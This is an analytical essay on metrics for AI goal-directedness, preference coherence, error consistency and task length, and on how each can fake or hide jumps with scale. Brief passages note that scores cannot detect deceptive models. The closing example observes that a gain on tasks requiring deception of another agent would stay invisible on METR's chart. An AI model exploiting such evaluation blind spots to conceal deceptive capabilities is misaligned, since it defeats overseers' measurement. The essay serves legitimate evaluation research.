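MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a formula. They start with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves the goal. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Randomness here means entropy, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the agent except that it pursues the goal with a certain degree of success. For a single decision, the resulting model of the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

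exp(β × expected utility of the action)

When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the model agent chooses the best action more and more reliably. MEG is then

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln q_β(action) − ln(1/k)]

where q_β(action) is the probability the model agent gives to the action the real system took, *k* is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions. The score is therefore the improvement in prediction from assuming that the system pursues the goal instead of acting at random. It uses natural logarithms, like the loss of a language model.

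In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at either end. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is ln 2, about 0.69, which makes the model mouse also go towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. On average, the model gives the real mouse's choice a log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

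### Steady change on an accelerating scale

For one choice between two actions, MEG equals ln 2 minus the entropy of the choice:

MEG = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Here *p* is the probability of choosing the action that serves the goal. If *p* rises by 0.1 from each model to the next, the scores are:

| Probability of pursuing the goal | MEG | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | – |
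| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Each step changes the behaviour by the same amount, but the last adds about 16 times as much to the score as the first. Near *p* = 0.5, MEG is approximately 2(*p* − 0.5)², so halving the distance from chance divides the score by four. Small samples make low scores even harder to interpret, because the best-fitting β also fits chance imbalances in the choices. A mouse that chose at random 25 times would score about 0.02 on average, the same as the true score of a mouse with *p* = 0.6.

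This makes steady change look as if it is speeding up, but for a single choice it isn't enough to create a jump. MEG covers the middle 80 percent of its rise while *p* goes from 0.68 to 0.99, about 61 percent of the distance from 0.5 to 1. The climb is therefore about three quarters as wide as it would be if MEG rose in a straight line with *p*. If nearly all of a rise in MEG happens within a tenth of the expected range of scale, this formula can't fully explain it.

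In longer tasks, the distortion can be much greater. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent tries to reach a goal square without straying onto a cliff, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. Each agent made a fixed share of its moves at random and otherwise made the best move. As the random share fell from 90 to 60 percent, MEG for the environment's own reward stayed at or below 0.04. It then rose to 0.20, 0.50, 0.95, 1.5 and 2.4 with each further drop of ten points. Someone who plotted these scores without knowing how the agents worked might well conclude that goal-directedness had emerged about halfway through the range.

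In the next experiment, an agent that always made the best move scored 37.8 for a goal of one square. Assuming the settings were otherwise the same, removing the last 10 percent of random moves raised the score about sixteenfold. This is probably because MEG's model agent must earn the same average reward as the real one. Even a few random moves beside a cliff greatly reduce that average. A maximum-entropy agent that earns so little makes poor moves almost everywhere, so it poorly predicts an agent that plays perfectly nine times out of ten. A series of models that made steadily fewer random errors could therefore produce a real jump in this score when the last errors disappeared.

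### More decisions, other goals and avoidance

MEG adds up over decisions. If a mouse makes ten separate choices like the one above, each with a *p* of 0.8, its total MEG is 1.93, and for a hundred choices it is 19.3. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence for goal-directed behaviour over random behaviour, and longer tasks provide more evidence. But newer models often get longer tasks, so total MEG would rise even if the models' behaviour at each decision hadn't changed. Dividing total MEG by its largest possible value, the sum of ln *k* over all decisions, removes this effect.

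The score also depends on which utility functions the evaluator considers. In CliffWorld, the agent that made 10 percent of its moves at random scored 2.4 for the environment's reward. When MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the same behaviour, the score was 26.1. They also made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to two, three and four, and measured an optimal agent each time. MEG for the stated goal went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. When the network searched for the utility function, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agents were heading for the nearest squares of the goal, so a narrower goal described their behaviour better than the stated one.

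Such a search guarantees only a lower bound on the score, since it may miss the best utility function. For the one-square goal, it found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the known reward. If the search succeeded for one model but got stuck for the next smaller models, the scaling curve would appear to show a jump in goal-directedness.

Consistent avoidance of a goal also counts as goal-directed. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 20 percent of the time has the same MEG as one that goes 80 percent of the time, because knowing about the cheese helps equally to predict both. A series of models with a *p* of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would score 0.19, 0 and 0.19. Without the middle model, the scores wouldn't show that the behaviour had reversed. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction, making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

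MEG describes behaviour only in the situations that the system actually meets, so Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs would have the same score under the normal rules, although only one can cope with a change of rules. A tiny change in behaviour could also produce a large jump in MEG. Two systems that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of the task in different places, and MacDermott and colleagues note that their scores can then differ by any amount.

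So far, these warnings are mostly about curves that nobody has plotted. MacDermott and colleagues tested only artificial agents in small grids, and they warn that calculating MEG may be intractable in larger settings. It also requires running many different policies in the environment, so records of past behaviour aren't enough. For language models, it is also difficult to choose what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend on the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. We would therefore learn very little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

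### Whose description of the goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard object that such scores aren't objective, mainly because they depend on a chosen goal. Some of their examples are less damaging than they look. In one, the cheese is missing, so every route is equally good and random wandering looks the same as a search for cheese. MEG is 0 in this case. They reply that 0 is also the maximum there, which would make every behaviour equally goal-directed. A simpler reading is that a score of 0 means the behaviour provides no evidence either way. They also accept that GD may avoid some of these problem cases because it accounts for what the agent can do.

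Deciding how precisely to specify the goal is a harder problem. A tennis player who wants to win may also want to win by a certain margin or within a certain time, and many matches fit all of these goals. The choice of goal can determine whether a curve jumps. Suppose four successive models reach the cheese in 12, 10, 8 and 6 moves. If the goal is to reach the cheese, all four succeed and the curve is flat. If the goal is to reach it within nine moves, the first two fail and the last two succeed, which looks like a jump. If the goal is to reach it as quickly as possible, the models improve steadily.

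Goal-directedness is even harder to score when other agents are present. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. One moves away from it, perhaps because it has a poor sense of smell or because it is bluffing to mislead its rival. A score that assumes there are no other agents can't distinguish these explanations, and adding each mouse's beliefs about the other quickly makes the calculation unmanageable. This is a serious gap for evaluators who worry about deceptive models.

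Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring agency requires first choosing a reference frame, which includes where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so some further principle has to rule that goal out. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

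The best reply comes from Dennett's later essay *Real Patterns* (1991). One can always describe a picture of 900 black and white dots by listing every dot. If the dots form regular bars with a few errors, a description that gives the rule for the bars and lists the errors is shorter. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Different observers may notice different patterns in the same picture, and all of those patterns can be real.

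MEG measures almost exactly this kind of saving. Recording 1,000 of the mouse's choices one by one takes 1,000 bits. An efficient code needs only about 722 bits for someone who knows where the cheese was each time and that the mouse goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The saving of 0.28 bits per choice is the mouse's MEG of 0.19 in different units. An observer has to consider where the cheese is to find this saving, but there would be no saving to find if the mouse moved at random. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett makes a similar point about Martians who predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order. They miss a real pattern if they don't realise that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

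This reply defends comparisons between models more convincingly than it defends any single score. If the description of the goal, the set of actions and the environment are all fixed, it is a fact about two models that the goal predicts one's behaviour better than the other's. But different descriptions may not show a jump in the same place, as the four cheese-seeking models demonstrate. Rajcic and Søgaard would themselves accept such scores as useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Anyone who reports a jump therefore needs to say which goal it concerns, and the case is stronger if the jump also appears under other reasonable descriptions of that goal.

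### Reading the two scores side by side

Neither team plotted its score against scale alone. Everitt and colleagues compared models from three companies, which differ in much more than size. The definitions nevertheless determine how the scores should respond to particular changes from one model to the next:

| Change between models | GD | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities jump, and the model uses the same share of them | Stays flat | Rises if the goal now predicts behaviour better |
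| The model starts using abilities it already had | Jumps | Rises, most steeply near perfect play |
| The model stops coasting on the whole task and on its parts | Can stay flat | Rises |
| Consistent pursuit turns into equally consistent avoidance | Falls below zero | Stays the same unless the score has a sign |
| Each decision is as good as before, but there are twice as many | Stays about the same | Doubles |
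| The model takes up a goal that nobody stated | Falls only if the stated goal suffers | Rises only if the evaluator considers a utility function for the new goal |

If GD jumps while the full-use return stays the same, this suggests that the model has begun to use its abilities differently. If MEG jumps while GD stays flat, better abilities are a more likely cause, although less than full effort on the subtasks could produce the same pattern. An evaluator can check both interpretations by publishing the three returns behind each GD score and the choice probabilities behind each MEG score. If a score jumps but none of these numbers do, the jump comes from the formula.

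## Scores for consistency of preferences and errors

GD and MEG measure how well a system pursues a goal that an evaluator has stated or found by searching. Two other scores measure consistency and do not require a chosen goal. The first tests whether a model's choices between pairs of outcomes fit a single ranking. The second tests whether a model makes the same mistakes each time it repeats a task, so it requires a task with a right answer. Their results seem to conflict, because larger models look more coherent on the first score and sometimes less coherent on the second.

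### Fitting a utility function to paired choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

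They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ_x and spread σ_x, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. This gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the means are equal. If both spreads are 1, a gap of 1 between the means gives a 76 percent chance of choosing the better outcome, and a gap of 3 gives 98 percent.

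There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only 8,965 of them, concentrating on outcomes whose estimated utilities were close. They tested the fitted utilities on other pairs, chosen at random. Mazeika and colleagues also ran the procedure on a program that answers at random, which gives a baseline for each score:

| Score | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fit: share of new choices that the utilities predict | 50.3% | 92.0% |
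| Confidence: average share of answers going to the more popular outcome | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Cycles: share of triples with circular preferences | about 33% | about 2.5% |

The baseline for confidence is above 50 percent because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly. By my calculation, the more common side gets 58.8 percent of the tosses on average.

All three scores improved in more capable models. But the researchers plotted them against accuracy on MMLU, the set of exam questions that Du and colleagues used, rather than against parameters or computation. MMLU accuracy can stay flat and then climb as models grow, so a score that improves steadily with MMLU accuracy could improve suddenly with model size, or the reverse.

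### How quickly cycles should disappear

A model has circular preferences if it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. No utility function can represent such choices. Mazeika and colleagues report that the probability of a cycle falls sharply with scale, to below 1 percent for the largest models. (GPT-4o's figure of 2.5 percent shows that this isn't true of every leading model they tested.)

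A sharp fall might suggest that a value system suddenly comes together at some size, but gradually improving consistency could also cause one. Suppose that a model ranks the kayak above the horse and the horse above the parrot, and that each comparison follows this order with probability *p*, independently of the others. A cycle can arise in two ways. The model may get only the kayak–parrot comparison wrong, with probability p²(1 − p), or get only that comparison right, with probability p(1 − p)². Adding these gives

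cycle rate = p(1 − p)

Real comparisons aren't equally reliable, since a model is more likely to choose inconsistently between two similar prizes than between a kayak and an asteroid strike. Suppose that the outcomes fall into *g* groups of equal size, and that the model always ranks the groups correctly but chooses at random within a group. A cycle is possible only if all three outcomes come from the same group, which has a probability of 1/g². Random choices within a group form a cycle a quarter of the time, so the cycle rate is 1/(4g²). Since the share of comparisons that follow a fixed order is p = 1 − 1/(2g), this equals (1 − p)².

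| Comparisons that follow the order, *p* | Cycles if all comparisons are equally reliable | Cycles if errors occur only between near-equals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.01% |

A steady rise in *p* can therefore explain all of the reported fall in the cycle rate. GPT-4o's cycle rate of 2.5 percent corresponds to a *p* of about 0.975 if all comparisons are equally reliable and 0.84 if errors occur only between near-equals. Its fit of 92 percent lies between the two. The cycle rate and the fit look like two measurements of the same improvement, so the cycle rate isn't separate evidence of a sudden gain in coherence.

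Some of the sharpness may come from how the researchers process and present the answers. They plot the rate of cycles on a logarithmic axis, which stretches out the lowest rates. If all comparisons are equally reliable, raising their reliability from 0.9 to 0.99 covers about two thirds of the vertical distance between cycle rates of 25 percent and 1 percent.

Majority voting can also steepen the curve. When calculating the fit, the researchers treat the outcome that wins most of the 20 answers as the model's choice. If each answer independently has a 60 percent chance of following the order, the majority follows it about 81 percent of the time (counting ties as half). At 70 percent, the majority follows it about 97 percent of the time. If the researchers also use majority choices to count cycles, the cycle rate would fall from 25 percent to about 3 percent while the reliability of single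 answers rose only from 50 to 70 percent.

There is still a limit to how sharp a fall these effects can explain. If all comparisons are equally reliable, then even with majority voting, the middle 80 percent of the fall is spread over about a third of the range of single-answer reliability from 0.5 to 1. If reliability rises steadily with scale but nearly all of the fall happens within a tenth of the range tested, there must be another cause.

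The exact cycle rates also need some caution. Random answers should give 25 percent, not 33, and the way Mazeika and colleagues treat ties may partly explain the difference. The appendix they cite for their counting method doesn't describe it.

### What a forced choice reveals

Some models tend to choose the same letter regardless of which outcome it stands for. For example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model expresses indifference by always choosing the same letter, and they found that averaging over both orders improved the fit of the utilities across a wide range of models.

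This is a reasonable interpretation of GPT-4o's answers, but a habit of choosing one letter can also create a threshold. Suppose a model answers "A" unless it prefers the other outcome strongly enough to overcome the habit. Averaged over both orders, its choices stay at 50–50 while the preference is weak and then switch to 100 percent. A preference that strengthened steadily with scale would therefore seem to appear suddenly. As with multiple-choice scores, the average across pairs would jump only if many pairs switched at about the same model size.

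The wording of the question matters too. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model may judge outcomes against its own beliefs about the current state of the world. For instance, a model that believes cancer has already been cured might place little value on news of a cure.

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that models may interpret the question as asking which news they would rather hear, not which group of people they would save. When the critic reran some comparisons with wording that also stated who would die, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. Mazeika replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match, but agreed that the models don't have a single utility function.

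The researchers' own checks were more reassuring, with rankings staying similar across seven languages, different phrasings and long passages of unrelated software code. But they tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so we don't know whether stability across wordings increases with scale, or whether any increase is gradual. Small models may also score poorly because they can't handle the question format, as happened with some of Zhao and colleagues' copies of Qwen2.5 on MMLU.

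*Do LLMs Have Desires* makes a more basic objection to paired choices. People show that they value something by acting to get it, and that they value one thing more than another by working harder for it. Paired choices give a model no opportunity to do either. The paper proposes instead telling a model that an outcome will happen if the model performs well on a task, and then measuring how well it performs.

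*Utility Engineering* tests models with open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This shows that two ways of asking give similar answers, but not that the model would work to save the painting. I would therefore treat a high fit as evidence of consistent stated preferences, which an agent could have without being very goal-directed.

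### Splitting error into bias and variance

A model that fails at a task may be consistently pursuing something else, or it may be behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much each kind of failure contributes. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = squared bias + variance

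Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

Coding tests give the simplest example. If a model's program passes a certain test on a share *r* of attempts, the error is 1 − r, the squared bias is (1 − r)² and the variance is r(1 − r). For that single test, error-incoherence is therefore *r*, the pass rate. A model that passes 10 percent of the time scores 0.1, and one that passes 90 percent scores 0.9. The better model gets the higher incoherence score because it fails too rarely for its failures to look systematic.

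Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. As of December 2026, all of these are well behind the best models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

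The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as the shorter ones, so a higher pass rate can't explain why their errors were much less consistent. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer on attempts where it is already uncertain.

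Raising the reasoning budget in the models' settings reduced error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to notice and correct mistakes. Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't use this remedy because it can't undo its actions and try again.

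The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model spent on them. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easiest questions. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. As models grew, squared bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models gave broadly similar results, except that error-incoherence didn't rise on Llama 3's hardest MMLU questions.

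The rise on hard questions is weaker evidence than the result on reasoning length. A small model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0, so a larger model that sometimes finds the right answer must score higher. That higher score reflects an improvement and doesn't imply that the larger model is worse at sticking to a goal.

In a separate experiment that comes closer to goal pursuit, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, squared bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective before they can pursue it reliably over many steps. We would expect this result if goal-directedness has several components and knowing the target develops before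 staying on course.

### How the ratio can mislead

Because error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error, it can rise while both squared bias and variance fall. If both are 0.10, the ratio is 0.50. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03, the ratio is 0.75, even though its total error is a fifth as large and its consistent error, measured by squared bias, is a tenth as large. A rising ratio can also hide growth in consistent error. If squared bias doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 while variance rises from 0.01 to 0.06, the ratio again goes from 0.50 to 0.75.

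Averaging over difficulty can also hide trends. Suppose that easy and hard questions contribute equally to the error at every model size. If error-incoherence falls from 0.6 to 0.4 on the easy questions as models grow, and rises from 0.4 to 0.6 on the hard ones, the combined score stays at 0.5. The opposite trends cancel out, much as they did in Wu and Lo's study of accuracy.

The combined score can also change when the ratio within each group stays the same. Suppose the ratio is always 0.3 on easy questions and 0.7 on hard ones. A small model with an error of 0.30 on each group has a combined score of 0.50. If a larger model's error is 0.03 on the easy questions and 0.27 on the hard ones, its combined score is 0.66, because most of its remaining errors are on hard questions. If the errors on easy questions disappeared suddenly, the combined score would jump.

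Smooth scaling laws alone produce a much more gradual curve. If squared bias falls as N^−α and variance falls more slowly, as N^−β, then

error-incoherence = 1 / (1 + k N^−(α−β))

where *k* is a constant. This is an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis. To go from 0.1 to 0.9, the model has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/(α−β)), which is 81 if the exponents differ by 1 and about 6,600 if they differ by 0.5. A rise of that size within a tenfold increase in scale would require a difference of about 1.9. If the measured slopes are closer together than that, either the bias or the variance must have changed abruptly, or the mix of questions behind the errors must have shifted.

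### Why the two studies can both be right

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent with scale, while Hägele and colleagues found that the errors of larger models are often less coherent. The first finding covers all of a model's choices, and the second covers only its failures. For example, a model that pursues the right goal on 99 percent of attempts and fails at random on the rest is highly goal-directed, but nearly all of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 1.

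They also treat repeated answers differently. Suppose a model prefers the kayak to the horse on 70 percent of attempts. The utility fit takes the majority answer as the model's choice, which a utility function can predict perfectly. Hägele and colleagues' method would count the other 30 percent as inconsistency. Averaging many answers reveals a stable tendency that a single answer may not follow.

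Task length also matters. A model can choose between two outcomes by writing one letter, but repairing software can take it dozens of actions. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent over longer sequences, and that larger models were more consistent on easy questions. Both sets of results would follow if larger models had clearer preferences but still drifted on long tasks. Nobody has tested this by applying both scores to the same models on tasks of varying length.

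Neither study can establish whether coherence jumps. Mazeika and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, enough to notice a large change between neighbouring sizes but not to measure how abrupt it is. Their main plots also combine several model families. Hägele and colleagues summarised their results with straight lines on logarithmic axes, which would smooth over any jump. Both groups tested finished models, without repeated training runs at each size, so one unusual run could look like a threshold.

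## Success rates and task length

Evaluators of AI agents mostly use simpler scores, either the share of tasks an agent completes or the length of task it can manage. Both scores mix the agent's ability with its pursuit of the goal.

### Success rates near zero

An evaluator learns little from a success rate of zero unless the agent made many attempts. If an agent fails all *n* attempts, the highest true success rate *r* compatible with that result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, satisfies (1 − r)^n = 0.05. This makes *r* 39 percent for 6 attempts and 1 percent for 300. Hu and colleagues dealt with this problem by sampling up to 100,000 answers, but an agent may need hours for a single attempt.

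In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for estimating an agent's success rate with fewer attempts in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The first splits a task into milestones. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone with the earlier work already done, measure how often it reaches the next one, and multiply the rates. If a task has three stages and the agent passes each 10 percent of the time, it completes the whole task once in a thousand attempts. About 270 attempts at each stage, or 810 in all, would estimate this rate as precisely as 10,000 attempts at the whole task. In the second method, the agent proposes several next actions, an expert picks the best, and the evaluators lower the estimated success rate to account for the help. If the expert picks from ten options, for instance, they divide the estimate by ten.

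Højmark and colleagues checked both methods later that year, in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. The estimates varied less than those from plain repetition, but they were often too low. The milestone method underestimated success on many realistic tasks, and the expert method underestimated it on every task, by a larger margin. The milestone method can give low estimates because an agent may reach the goal by a route that skips the evaluators' milestones. The expert method can do so because several of the proposed actions may work. If five of the ten actions proposed at a step would have worked, the agent had an even chance at that step, but the method counts it as one in ten. After four such steps, the estimate is 625 times too low.

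A milestone estimate could level off just as the real success rate rises sharply, because more capable agents are probably more likely to find routes that the evaluators didn't plan for. A constant underestimate would do little to distort a scaling curve. Milestones are still useful as a partial-credit score, because they show where an agent gets stuck.

### From step accuracy to task length

Instead of fixing the task and measuring success, an evaluator can fix the success rate and measure how long a task can be before the agent drops below it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this length from step accuracy, the probability *p* of getting one step right. They assume that *p* is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. The chance of completing *t* steps is then p^t, the same product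 that lies behind the all-or-nothing score. Setting it equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for the length gives

H = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Errors per 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising step accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the tasks an agent can complete half the time about ten times as long. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 does the same, although the gain is less than one percentage point. When accuracy is high, the task length at 50 percent success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If the error rate falls as a power of model size, the length rises as a power of model size, which gives a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. A real jump in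 length should still be visible on that plot.

The formula no longer holds if the agent can repair its mistakes. Suppose that step accuracy is 0.99. An agent that fixes none of its errors has a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. If it fixes half of them, it has the same chance on a 138-step task, and if it fixes 90 percent, on a 693-step task. An agent that suddenly learned to check its work could therefore manage far longer tasks without getting better at any single step, and the increase in task length would be a jump on any axis.

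### Adding numbers for as long as possible

Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge to test how well real models fit these assumptions. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

The tests covered four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept an accurate total for many more turns, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant step accuracy of 0.99, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point, and reaching it in 15 corresponds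 to a step accuracy of about 0.955. Part of the shortfall may come from the task's design, because the total starts at zero and the first turn needs no real addition.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct record, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell for all of these models, including the largest. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to predict the most likely continuation tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

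Self-conditioning can't explain the short lengths in the first experiment, because a run there counted as a failure from its first mistake and later mistakes couldn't change the result. It matters more for ordinary agents, which might otherwise recover. It also affects the milestone method, because an agent that starts each stage with someone else's correct work never has to continue from its own errors. That would make the estimate too high, the opposite of the bias that Højmark and colleagues found.

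By contrast, Qwen3 models set to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at the task rather than continue a pattern, or because their earlier reasoning no longer appeared in the record.

The researchers also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, failed at four. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could add more than 100. A curve that included both types of model could show a large jump unrelated to size. Among the leading models of 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 numbers and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If the formula holds, those lengths correspond to one error in about 1,900 steps and one in about 9,750, so both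 models would appear perfect on a short test.

### METR's time horizon

Most real work doesn't divide into equal steps that an evaluator can count. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon, with 170 tasks for testing skills in research and software engineering. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. For each agent, METR fits the curve

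ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log2(t)

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, α reflects the agent's general ability, and β is how quickly success falls with each doubling of *t*. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the fitted curve crosses 50 percent, which is 2^(α/β). It isn't how long the agent can work by itself, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

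Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% horizon as more useful than the 50% horizon for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. Both come from the same curve, and the 80% horizon is always shorter. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's original figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, but it would be only 3.1 times as long if every minute of human work carried the same risk of a fatal error. GPT-5's two horizons imply that its success rate falls from 90% to 10% over roughly a 220-fold range of task lengths, compared with a 22-fold range if the risk per minute were constant.

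A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83 percent of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result. If each attempt had independently succeeded with the probability the fitted curve predicts, the figure would have been about 60 percent. A 50% horizon is therefore more a measure of which tasks an agent can do than of how often it succeeds at each one.

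### How the choice of tasks changes the curve

In January 2026, METR revised the test, increasing the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the others. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a late 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. As a result, GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times as long as the older model's to 59 times as long. Most of the change came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and none of it came from the models.

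Equal increases in time horizon may not represent equal increases in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used the results to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people, instead of assuming that each doubling of that time adds the same difficulty. Their curves predicted success better on tasks they had held back. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

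This could make a small gain in ability look like a jump. A model that became slightly better at tasks of this difficulty would start passing 4-minute and 15-minute tasks at about the same point, so its true horizon would jump from about 4 minutes to about 15. METR's method assumes a straight line, so it smooths out this jump. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, closely match their own estimates of general ability, more closely than they match the horizons from the better-fitting curve. METR's horizons may therefore be the better guide to jumps in ability, even though they are less accurate.

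### Jumps that a single curve would hide

The fitted curve summarises an agent's results on all the tasks with two numbers, so a sudden change on a few tasks has little effect. Suppose the 228 tasks were spread evenly over 16 doublings of length, from two seconds to about 36 hours. Doubling the horizon would mean completing about 14 more tasks. If a new model always succeeded on three related tasks that its predecessor always failed, its horizon would grow by only about 16 percent. This change would be important if all three tasks required deceiving another agent, but nobody would notice it on METR's chart, where the 95 percent interval for a recent model can stretch from half the estimate to more than twice it.

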